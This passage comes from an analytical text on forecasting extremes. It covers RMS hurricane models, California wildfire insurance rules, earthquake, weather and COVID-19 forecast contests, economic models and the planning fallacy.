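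RMS relied on expert judgement. *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John, 2010) reports that the company brought four scientists together in a Bermuda hotel in October 2005, six weeks after Hurricane Katrina. It asked them how many hurricanes would form and reach land from 2006 to 2010, then averaged their answers. The expected number of major hurricanes striking the United States rose from 0.63 to 0.90 a year. One of the four, Jim Elsner, later said, "We were just winging it." Another, Kerry Emanuel, came to doubt that anyone could make a credible five-year prediction, but a third, Tom Knutson, said he would give the same assessment again. RMS told The Royal Gazette, in *RMS denies its computer models are based on 'faulty science'*, that it had combined the experts' opinions with historical data and its own model.

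These changes soon affected insurers' finances. The rating agency A.M. Best adopted the five-year view, and the industry appeared to need another $82 billion of capital. Reinsurers raised their prices before RMS released the finished model. In Florida, a state commission must approve any hurricane model that insurers use to set home insurance rates. RMS withdrew its five-year model from review after learning that the commission's reviewers planned to reject it.

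The next five years were unusually quiet. According to StrategicRISK's *Models can't accurately predict hurricane losses, finds Karen Clark research*, the forecasts implied total insured losses of $60 billion to $70 billion for 2006–2010, but the actual total was $15.2 billion. Clark took the long-run models' average to be $10 billion a year, or $50 billion over the period, which would also have been far too high.

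Landfall counts give a slightly clearer comparison than losses, which a single storm can dominate. St. John reports that the RMS model implied at least 11 US hurricane landfalls over the five years, but only four hurricanes struck. The long-run average of 1.7 a year implied 8.5. If landfalls are independent, four or fewer would occur in about 7 percent of five-year periods when the expected number is 8.5, and in about 1.5 percent when it is 11. The long-run rate therefore fits better, though neither fits well. Hurricanes are also more frequent in some periods than in others, which makes five years of counts even weaker evidence.

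RMS defended its model in PropertyCasualty360 (2011), saying that it estimated an average over many possible five-year periods and did not predict the number of hurricanes in one of them. David Smith of EQECAT, another modeling firm, added that the result depended on "where to start the clock". Losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 to 2010 but $15 billion from 2004 to 2010, while the models gave $12 billion to $13 billion.

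RMS was right that one five-year period could not refute such an estimate. But this also meant that insurers were paying for forecasts whose accuracy nobody could establish within the period they covered. Smith's comparison is less convincing because it tests the forecasts partly on the 2004 and 2005 seasons, which had prompted the firms to raise them.

Clark was an interested party too, since she had run one of the three firms, and the company she founded afterwards, Karen Clark & Company, advised insurers on risk and now sells catastrophe models itself. Her total for the actual losses is not in doubt, because Smith's $3 billion a year gives almost the same figure. Her estimates of how many hurricanes each firm predicted are less certain, because the firms had not published those numbers. She assumed that landfalls would rise by the same percentage as losses, although part of the increase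 in losses came from stronger storms.

RMS convened a larger panel in 2008 and asked seven experts to rank 39 climate models. The expected number of major landfalls fell from 0.9 to 0.8 a year. Roger Pielke, who was on the panel, later ranked the models with a random number generator and got nearly the same result. This suggests that the forecast depended mostly on which models RMS had listed. Pielke thought those models were biased upwards.

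Pielke (2011), in *Hurricane Damage Risk and Predictions*, advised insurers to start from the historical record and treat any departure from it as a bet that they should justify. He found no upward trend in US hurricane landfalls since 1851. Scientists could offer reasons to expect more or fewer storms, but agreed on none of them. He also accepted that the climate could behave in ways not seen in the record, so the uncertainty might be larger than past variation suggests. Following his advice makes clear how much of an estimate comes from the record and how much from judgement, although it doesn't give the right hurricane frequency.

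AIR had dropped the sea-temperature forecast in 2007 and cut its increase to 16 percent. RMS kept its approach. RMS's original rate implied about ten major hurricane strikes on the United States from 2006 through 2016, and the long-run rate implied about seven. There were none until Harvey and Irma in 2017. InsuranceERM's *RMS responds to AIR's attack on hurricane risk modelling* records RMS's defence of its forecasts 12 years after it introduced them. RMS had applied its method to every five-year period in the previous 50 years and found that it predicted hurricane activity better than the long-term average did. This is weaker evidence than forecasts made in advance, because RMS ran the comparison itself on years whose outcomes it already knew.

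### California's wildfire rule

California required insurers to base the wildfire part of home insurance rates on their own past losses, while other states allowed them to use catastrophe models. According to the California Department of Insurance's *Notice of Proposed Action and Public Hearing* (2024), insurers had to average their claims over at least 20 years for every catastrophe except earthquakes and the fires that follow them.

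Like average flood damage in a 50-year record, a 20-year average of wildfire claims depends on whether the period includes a rare disaster. If an insurer pays $10 million in an ordinary year and has a 1-in-50 chance each year of a $1 billion fire, its true average loss is about $30 million a year. The 20-year average is $10 million if the period contains no such fire and $59.5 million if it contains one. Homeowners whose premiums are based on this average pay too little before the fire and about twice what they should afterwards.

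A model with the right probability would give about $30 million every year. If it put the fire at 1 in 25 instead, it would give about $50 million a year, and homeowners would pay far too much without any sudden increase to alert them.

The department argued that climate change was making past losses a poorer guide to future ones. By its count, 14 of the deadliest and most destructive fires in California's history have occurred since 2017. Some of the increase may reflect building in fire-prone areas, just as coastal building raised hurricane losses, but in either case an insurer that averages its old claims without adjustment would underestimate its losses. The department also wanted insurers to cover more homes in dangerous areas, and their past claims come only from the homes they covered before. If a town clears its brush, a 20-year average would take years to reflect the benefit, while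 a model could include it immediately. These are good reasons to want a causal model, but they don't show that the available models estimate these effects correctly.

Insurers made many of the same arguments. Insurance Journal's *Report from California Insurers Calls for More Freedom* describes a comparison of the two methods that three insurance associations commissioned from the consulting firm Milliman. Milliman found that rates based on past losses can rise drastically after a fire, while modelled rates can be smoother. It also found that the old method discouraged insurers from covering risky homes and rewarded them for dropping those they already covered, since this let them avoid asking for larger rate increases. The insurers who paid for the study wanted the rule changed, but the problem with averaging past losses follows from arithmetic.

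Consumer groups disagreed about the use of models. Consumer Watchdog opposed it, and Carrier Management (2025) reports opponents' concern that models could raise rates. United Policyholders cautiously supported the change. In the group's *California to allow catastrophe modeling for insurance rates*, its director, Amy Bach, called it "a solution that we are going to try" and expected rates to rise regardless.

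At the end of 2024, California completed a regulation that allows insurers to use wildfire models. In return, major insurers that use them must cover homes in the highest-risk areas at a rate of at least 85 percent of their statewide market share, according to the California Department of Insurance's *In a California “first,” Commissioner Lara announces enforcement of regulation* (2024). An insurer with 10 percent of the state market would need at least 8.5 percent of the market in those areas. If more homeowners get insurance after the change, this requirement may be the reason, so wider coverage would not show that the models are accurate.

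By August 2025, the department had finished reviewing models from Verisk (AIR's parent company), Karen Clark & Company and Moody's. It expected to spend about $2.2 million a year on such reviews, which let the public examine how a model works. But their formal purpose was to decide what information about a model an insurer must include when applying for new rates. A model could complete the review without having predicted the losses from any later fire. The modelling firms can also keep confidential any information that the department decides is not relevant to rates.

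Any insurer can use any of the three models, and hurricane estimates suggest that the choice could matter a great deal. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) reports estimates of insurers' losses if a storm followed Andrew's track now, roughly $100 billion from RMS and Verisk and $70 billion from Karen Clark & Company. Since the storm is the same, the firms must disagree about local winds, property or damage, for which they have the most data. Wildfire modellers must also estimate where fires will start and how they will spread. If their results differ by as much, an insurer could justify very different premiums for the same homes by switching models.

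By July 2026, 11 groups of home insurers and two large commercial insurers had committed to expand in California, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Insurance surge expanding options for Californians in wildfire distressed areas* (2026). Liberty Mutual asked to expand in the riskiest areas without a further rate increase. The state is also paying for a public wildfire model. The department's *The California Public Wildfire Model* lists October 2026 as the expected date for a grant to the universities that will build it. Once the model is built, researchers and homeowners could compare its estimates with those of the private models, but they would need years of data on fire losses to find out which was most accurate.

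## Forecast contests between statistical and causal models

California has reviewed three wildfire models, and nobody yet knows which is the most accurate. Researchers in other fields have tackled similar questions with contests, in which rival methods forecast the same outcomes and the organisers score them by the same rule. Such contests have compared statistical and causal models of earthquakes, weather, epidemics and economies, which was not possible with backtests of banks' VaRs.

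### Registering and scoring forecasts

The fairest contests score only forecasts that modellers submitted before the outcomes occurred. Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer (2017), in *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California*, call these prospective tests. Suppose a seismologist builds a model today from earthquakes before 2011 and tests it on the following decade. The model doesn't use the test data, but the seismologist already knows that a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near Ridgecrest, California, in 2019, and may unconsciously have chosen a method that does well there. Strader and colleagues do not consider such a test rigorous. Registering forecasts in advance also stops modellers from dropping the ones that failed. The main drawback is the delay, since a ten-year forecast takes ten years to test.

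A common way to score a probability forecast is to take the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose one engineer puts the chance of a flood in the river town next year at 20 percent and another puts it at 5 percent. These are their log scores, where a higher number (closer to zero) is better:

| Outcome | Forecast of 20% | Forecast of 5% |
|---|---|---|
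| Flood | ln 0.20 = −1.61 | ln 0.05 = −3.00 |
| No flood | ln 0.80 = −0.22 | ln 0.95 = −0.05 |

A score from one year is weak evidence of skill, so organisers average the scores over many forecasts. If such floods occur in 10 percent of years, the first engineer will average −0.362 in the long run and the second −0.346. An engineer who said 10 percent would average −0.325, and no other figure would give a higher average. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

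Estimates of rare events remain hard to test even with proper scoring. If one engineer puts the yearly chance of a very large flood at 0.5 percent and another puts it at 1 percent, a single flood changes the gap between their log scores by as much as about 138 years without one.

### Earthquakes in California

Seismologists have run registered contests for two decades. The Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models working group organised the first, which lasted from the start of 2006 to the end of 2010. According to *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013), the group encouraged scientists to submit differing models because it expected to learn more from competition than from a consensus. Each forecast gave the expected number of earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more in every cell of a grid, with cells roughly 10 kilometres across. The Collaboratory for the Study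 of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) grew out of this contest and now runs similar tests around the world.

One entry was close to a pure base rate. Helmstetter, Kagan and Jackson mapped California's earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more since 1981 and smoothed the map, so that each small earthquake raised the forecast for the area around it. They converted this into rates of larger earthquakes with the Gutenberg–Richter law, a statistical pattern in which earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step of one magnitude, so about one in 900 earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more reaches 4.95. Unlike several other entries, theirs used no information about faults or what makes them slip, such as how fast faults slip, how the ground deforms between earthquakes, or simulations of friction on a network of faults.

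In *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I*, Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2013) compared 17 forecasts with the 31 earthquakes that occurred and found that the map based on small earthquakes performed best, with or without aftershocks. It did well because large earthquakes tend to strike near small ones, as Werner, Helmstetter and colleagues (2009) showed in *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California*. A few decades of data contain few large earthquakes, but enough small ones that the data can show where large ones are likely.

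Strader and colleagues also tested two forecasts that the US Geological Survey built for its earthquake hazard assessments. Both rely mainly on fault slip and ground deformation, with weights chosen by experts. In one, the probability on some faults drops after a large earthquake and rises again as stress builds. The small-quake map outperformed both from 2011 to 2015. It predicted too many earthquakes in total, whereas the Survey's forecasts passed every test of consistency with the data. However, it had given higher rates to several of the places where earthquakes struck.

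Information about causes might still improve the map. In *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models II*, Rhoades, Gerstenberger and colleagues (2014) built hybrids by multiplying the map's rates by a factor that depended on a second forecast. They chose the factors that best fitted the earthquakes of 2006–2010. Adding a model of plate motion and fault slip raised the log score by about 0.25 per earthquake, meaning the hybrid's rate was typically 28 percent higher at the places where earthquakes struck. In southern California, adding a map of ground strain raised the score by more than 0.5, which corresponds to a rate about 65 percent higher. These gains were calculated after a penalty for the number of fitted parameters. But they called tests in hindsight a poor substitute for prospective ones, and submitted 16 hybrids for the next contest.

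The hybrids' gains did not hold up on later earthquakes. Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, scored the 16 hybrids and six of the original forecasts on the 40 earthquakes from 2011 to 2020. None was significantly better than the small-quake map alone, although five of the hybrids had been significantly better in hindsight. For California as a whole, only two hybrids scored even slightly higher than the map, and both had added more information about past earthquakes rather than about faults or strain.

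However, forty earthquakes are too few to detect a modest improvement. If the difference between two forecasts' log scores has a standard deviation of 1 from one earthquake to the next, the margin of error on the average is about 0.3, which is more than the 0.25 that Rhoades and colleagues had found for the whole state. In southern California, where the test areas had 13 and 16 earthquakes, the margin is between 0.5 and 0.6. The contest gives good reason to distrust gains measured in hindsight, but it does not prove that data on faults and strain contain no useful information.

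The winning map wasn't especially accurate either. Like the other forecasts, it predicted too many earthquakes for an unusually quiet decade (California had 83 of this size in the 1990s). It also failed a test of earthquake locations, partly because three struck close together near Hawthorne, Nevada, where it had forecast a low rate.

Only five of the 40 earthquakes reached magnitude 6, and one reached 7, so few were large enough to cause serious damage over a wide area. Every forecast used the Gutenberg–Richter law to divide earthquakes among magnitudes, so Bayona and colleagues left out the magnitude test as uninformative. The contest therefore compared ideas about where earthquakes happen and barely tested the models' assumptions about the largest ones. An engineer who wants to know whether a fault could produce a magnitude 8 earthquake still needs evidence about the fault's length and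 how it slips.

Causal models have done somewhat better at forecasting aftershocks. When a fault slips, it increases the stress on some neighbouring faults and reduces it on others, and seismologists can calculate this Coulomb stress change. In the competing statistical model, the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, every earthquake raises the rate of further ones nearby, by an amount that fades with time and distance. Stress-based models did worse than statistical ones on the aftershocks of the 1992 Landers earthquake in California. But Cattania, Werner and colleagues (2018), in *The forecasting skill of physics-based seismicity models*, found that newer versions were about as good as ETAS on the earthquakes around Canterbury, New Zealand, from 2010 to 2012. Some hybrids did better than their statistical counterparts, but an ETAS model that stretched its aftershock zones along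 the faults was just as informative. The test was also run after the earthquakes had happened.

Stress-based models have rarely won prospective tests, according to *Spatial Clustering of Aftershocks Impacts the Performance of Physics-Based Earthquake Forecasting Models* (2021). The paper considers whether this is because aftershocks cluster so tightly that a model can do well just by predicting more earthquakes near recent ones. If so, ETAS forecasts most aftershocks well without any information about stress, and stress calculations can add little.

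In the largest test so far, *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* scored more than 50,000 next-day forecasts from 27 models against 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more between 2007 and 2018. About a quarter of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes, two thirds with the locations and 95 percent with the magnitudes. Newer models did better, as did those that used smaller earthquakes. The evidence on larger earthquakes is much thinner, since the supplement by Bayona, Serafini and colleagues compares the models over two periods that contained only seven and six earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more.

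### AI weather models and physics-based simulation

Weather forecasters have far more data and a much better causal model. A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and uses the equations of motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each cell changes over the next few minutes. It repeats this calculation until it reaches the forecast date. An AI weather model is a neural network trained on several decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 or 12 hours ahead from its present state. Most have no physical equations built in, so they are very large statistical models.

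The two approaches aren't fully independent. AI models mostly learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that fills the gaps between observations with a physics-based model. Most also need a physics-based system to estimate the weather at the start of each forecast. Nearly all the tests below used past years that the modellers had left out of the training data, which makes these tests less strict than the registered earthquake contests.

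AI weather models are now more accurate on average than physics-based models. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI models with the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, using temperatures over land in 2022. Each system produced an ensemble, a set of 50 or more slightly different forecasts that together give probabilities. Three days ahead, the average error score of Google's WeatherNext 2 was 25 percent lower than that of the physics-based ensemble, and the score of an operational version of GenCast, another Google model, was 17 percent lower.

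The average contains very few extreme events, so researchers have tested those separately. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) made strong cyclones unprecedented for an AI model, FourCastNet, by removing them from its training data. From the weather of 1979–2015, they removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, which excluded almost all cyclones of Category 3 or stronger. They had the model forecast 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, in which the pressure fell below 970 hectopascals. As a control, they trained another version after removing the same amount of data at random but keeping the strong cyclones.

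The control version forecast the Category 5 cyclones fairly well, though it made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong cyclones predicted that they would stop intensifying at about the strength of the strongest in its training data, with pressures barely below 980 hPa. If a cyclone was already stronger than that when the forecast began, this version predicted that it would weaken. Nothing in its output indicated that these forecasts were unreliable, and it forecast ordinary weather around the world as well as the control did.

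Sun and colleagues also removed strong cyclones from the training data for one ocean at a time. A version trained without strong western Pacific cyclones, but with many from elsewhere, predicted strong ones there with some success. For three of 13 cyclones, it did about as well as the version trained on all the data. Training on storms outside the tropics had not helped, although their pressures were just as low, because different processes drive them. An event may therefore be unprecedented for an AI model only if the training data contain nothing physically similar from any region.

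Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared AI and physics-based forecasts of real weather in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), which first appeared in 2025. They collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind went beyond anything in that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The 2020 data included 162,751 cases of record heat. Across all weather, most of the AI models had smaller temperature errors than HRES, the European Centre's most detailed physics-based forecast. On the record-breaking cases, HRES beat GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, three leading AI models, at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

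Wessel and colleagues object that this comparison was unfair to the AI models. Each model gave a single forecast and was trained to minimise squared error, which makes it predict the average of the possible outcomes. If there is an 80 percent chance of 34°C and a 20 percent chance of 40°C, the best forecast by that measure is 35.2°C, even if the model estimates the chance of 40°C perfectly. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can forecast 40°C.

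Wessel and colleagues also point to what statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. If we judge forecasters only on days when a record fell, someone who predicts a record every day will look excellent. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated this, and HRES also won when they selected cases in which the forecast, rather than the weather, broke the record. Averaging can't explain all of HRES's advantage either. In Wessel and colleagues' data, the HRES forecast was hotter than its ensemble's average in more than 80 percent of record cases. A simulation drawn at random from the ensemble would be hotter than the average about half the time, so HRES must have had some information, or a bias towards heat, that the ensemble lacked.

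AI models outperformed the physics-based ensemble on the better test, which scores forecast probabilities. For record heat three days ahead, Wessel and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not). WeatherNext 2's score was 24 percent better than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21 percent better. Depending on the forecast length, between 39 and 45 percent of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2. Weather services usually correct a physics-based model's output statistically before using it. A simple correction cut the share of records the ensemble missed to between 9 and 16 percent, but its Brier score remained worse than those of the AI models.

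The result depended on which data were treated as the true temperature. Wessel and colleagues used the European Centre's operational estimates, which contained 795,818 cases of record heat in 2022. ERA5 had 622,799, and only 317,268 were in both. When they used ERA5 instead, the AI models lost most of their advantage, and for some forecast lengths the physics-based ensemble did better on records. When they used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models did better again, with Brier scores for records 7 to 19 percent better. The European Centre has made its ensemble more detailed since 2022, so the gap may have changed.

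These records are also less extreme than they sound. In a stable climate with 39 earlier years of data, a given year has a 1-in-40 chance of setting a new record for one place, month and hour. The AI models' training data may also have included similar heat elsewhere, just as FourCastNet's included strong cyclones in other oceans. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out that AI models perform poorly on events beyond their training data.

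Results for cyclones are more mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the model behind WeatherNext 2 gave better probabilities for a cyclone's position than the physics-based ensemble in about 90 percent of the 41 cyclones that could be scored in 2025. It also located the strongest winds more accurately. But it and GenCast underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble came within 10 percent of the reference on average. Training models specifically to predict extreme events may reduce this problem. *TCBench* (2026), a set of standard tests for cyclone forecasts, found that such models clearly outperformed those trained only on global weather.

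The 2025 conclusion that physics-based models forecast record-breaking weather better than AI models therefore no longer holds for heat a few days ahead, at least against the best probabilistic AI models. It may still hold for the peak strength of cyclones. Nobody has shown that an AI model can forecast an event unlike anything in its training data, and Sun and colleagues' experiment gives strong reason to doubt that models like FourCastNet can.

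### COVID-19 forecasts and scenarios

Epidemics change people's behaviour, which changes the epidemic, so a model that describes the virus accurately can still forecast the next month badly. In April 2020, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Every week, teams submitted probability forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. By May 2022 the hub held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Some of the models were causal and simulated infection, recovery and death, while others were statistical and extrapolated recent counts.

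The organisers compared all the forecasts with a naive baseline, which predicted that next week's number would be the same as this week's, with a range based on the size of past weekly changes. They scored the ranges as well as the central forecasts. The score for a 95 percent range was its width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome fell outside it, and lower scores were better. A forecast of 100 to 200 deaths would score 100 if there were 150 deaths and 500 if there were 210. The final score was a weighted average over ranges of different widths.

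*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) examined 27 models that regularly forecast deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. Two thirds were more accurate than the baseline. The hub's combined forecast, built from all eligible submissions, was the most consistently accurate. Errors were three to five times as large for forecasts 20 weeks ahead as for forecasts one week ahead.

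*A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) reached less favorable conclusions. It applied a method for checking experts' probability estimates to 22 models' forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in 2021. Most models did worse than a naive baseline, and many gave ranges that were narrow and wrong. Models with good central forecasts did not necessarily have good ranges, which hospitals need because they have to prepare for the high end.

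Cases were harder to forecast than deaths, which follow infections by several weeks and can therefore be partly anticipated. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* found that most models beat the baseline overall but did worst when cases were changing quickly. As cases rose in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, when hospitals most needed a warning, the models' 95 percent ranges contained the actual number less than half the time.

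Neither causal nor statistical models clearly won these contests. Sherratt and colleagues compared 47 models from a similar European hub. After they adjusted for some teams having forecast harder places and periods than others, the differences between types of model were minimal. This is plausible for forecasts a few weeks ahead, because a causal model and an extrapolation both depend mainly on the latest counts.

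Health officials also wanted to know what would happen several months later under different policies, which they couldn't learn from an extrapolation. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, launched in December 2020, asked teams for projections of 3 to 24 months under stated assumptions. *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, explains that each round usually varied two things, such as how many people got vaccinated and whether a new variant appeared. With two settings for each, a team produced four projections.

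A scenario projection can be wrong because the model is wrong or because its assumptions did not come true. If a team projected 10,000 deaths assuming high vaccination, but vaccination was low and 20,000 people died, the model might still have been correct. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared the assumptions with events before assessing the projections. The scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until an unanticipated variant made them obsolete. When the assumptions held, the combined projection was more reliable than any single model's, and its ranges contained the outcome about as often as they should.

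This is one of the few successful tests of causal models' forecasts several months ahead, but it excludes periods when the models' assumptions were wrong. Someone planning hospital capacity in mid-2021 faced the risk of Omicron whether or not a scenario included it. The range of outcomes that planner faced was wider than any one scenario's range, and the hub's good results do not measure how much wider.

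### Growth, inflation and recessions

Central banks use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which are causal models in which households and firms plan based on their expectations. They use these models partly in response to Lucas's criticism of older ones. The usual statistical alternative is a vector autoregression, which predicts growth, inflation and interest rates from recent values of all three, without specifying what makes them move together.

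In *Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles* (2007), Smets and Wouters compared forecasts from a DSGE model of the US economy with those from vector autoregressions for 1990–2004. A vector autoregression was more accurate over the next few quarters, and the DSGE model was more accurate at longer horizons, up to three years. This made DSGE models respectable as forecasting tools. But 15 years contain only five separate three-year periods, so the evidence at the longest horizon is weak.

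In *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, Edge and Gürkaynak (2010) found that a DSGE model forecast inflation and growth very poorly in the calm years before the financial crisis, and that statistical models and the Federal Reserve's own staff did equally badly. They argued that these results were little evidence of whether the DSGE model was right. If a central bank successfully counteracts every predictable rise in inflation, only the unpredictable changes remain, so correct and incorrect models alike would have little success in forecasting inflation.

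Deep recessions are in the tail of this distribution, and there have been very few on which to test forecasts. Del Negro, Giannoni and Schorfheide (2015), in *Inflation in the Great Recession and New Keynesian Models*, showed that a DSGE model with a role for credit markets would have predicted a sharp contraction once it received data on the financial stress of late 2008. Economists had all the parts of this model before the crisis, but Del Negro and his colleagues chose to combine them afterwards, when it was already clear that credit markets had been crucial. The forecast also started after the investment bank Lehman Brothers had collapsed, so it predicted how the crisis would affect the economy, not the crisis itself.

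Agent-based models, a newer kind of causal model, simulate individual households and firms. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess, Hommes and Rabitsch, 2023) presents one of Austria with millions of simulated people and businesses, based on national accounts, census data and tables of what each industry buys from the others. The simulated people and businesses follow simple rules instead of calculating the best plan. The paper tests the model's forecasts on years after those used to set it up, and describes it as the first agent-based model that can compete with vector autoregressions and DSGE models.

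That accuracy is an achievement for a model with so many parts, since small errors in each could easily have added up to a useless forecast. But the model's firms base their expectations on a simple statistical forecast of growth and inflation, so some of the accuracy may come from that forecast rather than the detailed simulation. The model was then used to estimate the effects of Austria's COVID-19 lockdowns. The test years contained no lockdown, so the model's accuracy in those years is weak evidence for these estimates.

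### Horizon, data and the tail

The contests differ greatly in how much evidence they produced, and especially in how much of it concerned extremes.

| Contest | Forecast horizon | Outcomes scored | Extremes among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California earthquakes, 2011–2020 | Up to 10 years | 40 earthquakes | One of magnitude 7 or more |
| Temperature over land, 2022 | 12 hours to 5 days | A year of forecasts for about 350,000 grid cells | Hundreds of thousands of local heat records, many from the same heatwaves |
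| US COVID-19 deaths and cases, 2020–2021 | Mostly 1 to 4 weeks | Weekly counts by state | A few large waves |
| US economy, 1990–2004 | 3 months to 3 years | 60 quarters | No deep recession |

Statistical methods did best where the record contained many similar events, such as small earthquakes or ordinary days of weather. The four fields don't support a general rule that causal models do relatively better at longer horizons, where recent data are less useful. The DSGE results fit such a rule, as do those from the Canterbury earthquakes, where Strader and colleagues report that physics-based models did better over one-year periods. But in Zhang and colleagues' weather test, the AI models did relatively better at longer horizons.

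A model's average score can reveal little about how well it forecasts extremes. Sun and colleagues' two versions of FourCastNet forecast ordinary weather equally well, but one could not forecast a Category 5 cyclone. Chalumeau and colleagues note that cyclones occupy only about 0.5 percent of the grid points in global climate simulations. If a model had the same error at every point and that error doubled at the cyclone points, its average error would rise by only about 0.5 percent. A user who cares about cyclones would need a separate score for them, and there might be too few of the strongest cyclones to measure how well the model forecasts them.

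Accurate forecasts are also weak evidence that a model can predict the effects of interventions. The small-quake map may show better than any fault model where the next earthquakes will strike, but seismologists can't use it to work out whether injecting wastewater underground would cause more earthquakes. Some statistical models may have learned more about causes than their design suggests. Sun and colleagues cite a study in which AI weather models predicted how the atmosphere would respond to small, artificial disturbances quite unlike anything in their training data. Researchers can check such predictions against a physics-based model that they trust for other reasons, but they have no comparable model for an economy or an epidemic.

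The Scenario Modeling Hub came closest to testing what-if answers, but at most one of the scenarios in each round could come true. The estimated benefit of vaccination is the difference between projected deaths with low and high vaccination, so it could be badly wrong even if the one projection researchers could check was perfect.

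## Experiments and tournaments with human forecasters

People forecasting when a levee will be finished, or whether a government will fall this year, usually have no computer model to run and rely on judgement. They still have to choose between the historical record and a causal model. An engineer can add up the time each step of the levee project will take, which is an informal causal model, or check how long similar levees took. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, call reasoning from the case itself the inside view and reasoning from a reference class the outside view. They argue that people tend to treat each problem as unique, and that inside-view forecasts are too optimistic because they stay close to the plan.

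Kahneman, a psychologist, had made this mistake himself. In 1976 he was leading a team writing a course on decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of work, he asked everyone to write down how long a complete draft would take, and the answers centred on two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had done. According to Kahneman's *Beware the 'inside view'*, Fox replied that about 40 percent had never finished, the others had taken seven to ten years, and this team was slightly below average. Fox had already known this but had not used it in his own estimate. The team finished eight years later, and nobody used the course.

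### The planning fallacy

Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this pattern the planning fallacy. People who commit it believe their own project will go to plan, although they know most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) tested it in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* by asking Canadian psychology students to predict when they would finish real tasks.

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time |
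|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| Academic task planned for the coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Other task planned for the coming week, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| School project due soon | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% |

The averages leave out students who had still not finished when the researchers stopped checking, so the real delays were longer. The predictions were too early but still informative, since students who expected to take longer on their theses generally did (a correlation of 0.77).

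The thesis students also estimated when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. These estimates averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students finished by their own date. Their worst case was therefore slightly better than the typical outcome, which is a serious error for anyone who needs a range and not just a central estimate.

In the experiment with school projects, students thought aloud while they made their predictions. About 71 percent of their thoughts were plans for the work, 3 percent were about possible problems, and 1 percent were about past problems. On average, the students were 84 percent certain that they would finish in time, and 44 percent did.

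Buehler and colleagues then tried to make people use their own records. They gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due within one or two weeks, and the computer logged when each student finished. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group recalled this too, worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and described how that could happen.

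| Before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error in either direction | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions about the past | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 days | 29% |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 days | 38% |
| Recalled them and linked them to the tutorial | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 days | 60% |

Recalling the past made no significant difference to the predictions. Students admitted that they usually finished about a day before a deadline, but predicted that they would finish much earlier this time. Having students link their past experience to the tutorial removed the optimism, but the average error stayed the same because more students now predicted a date that was too late. Removing the optimism would help a university plan for 100 students, since the errors would largely cancel out, but it would not help an individual student predict his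 or her own finishing date.

It is also unclear whether the base rate caused the improvement. The third group had to write a story in which the tutorial took longer than planned, which is an exercise in the inside view, and Buehler and colleagues could not rule out that the story alone had the effect. The students' predictions were also not significantly correlated with their usual finishing times, though they should have been if the students had relied on those times.

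People are less optimistic about others than about themselves. In a final experiment, new students predicted when students from the first group would finish the tutorial. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the other person's past performance, compared with 2 percent of the first group. The observers were 1.7 days too pessimistic, while the first group had been 1.3 days too optimistic, and neither group was significantly more accurate.

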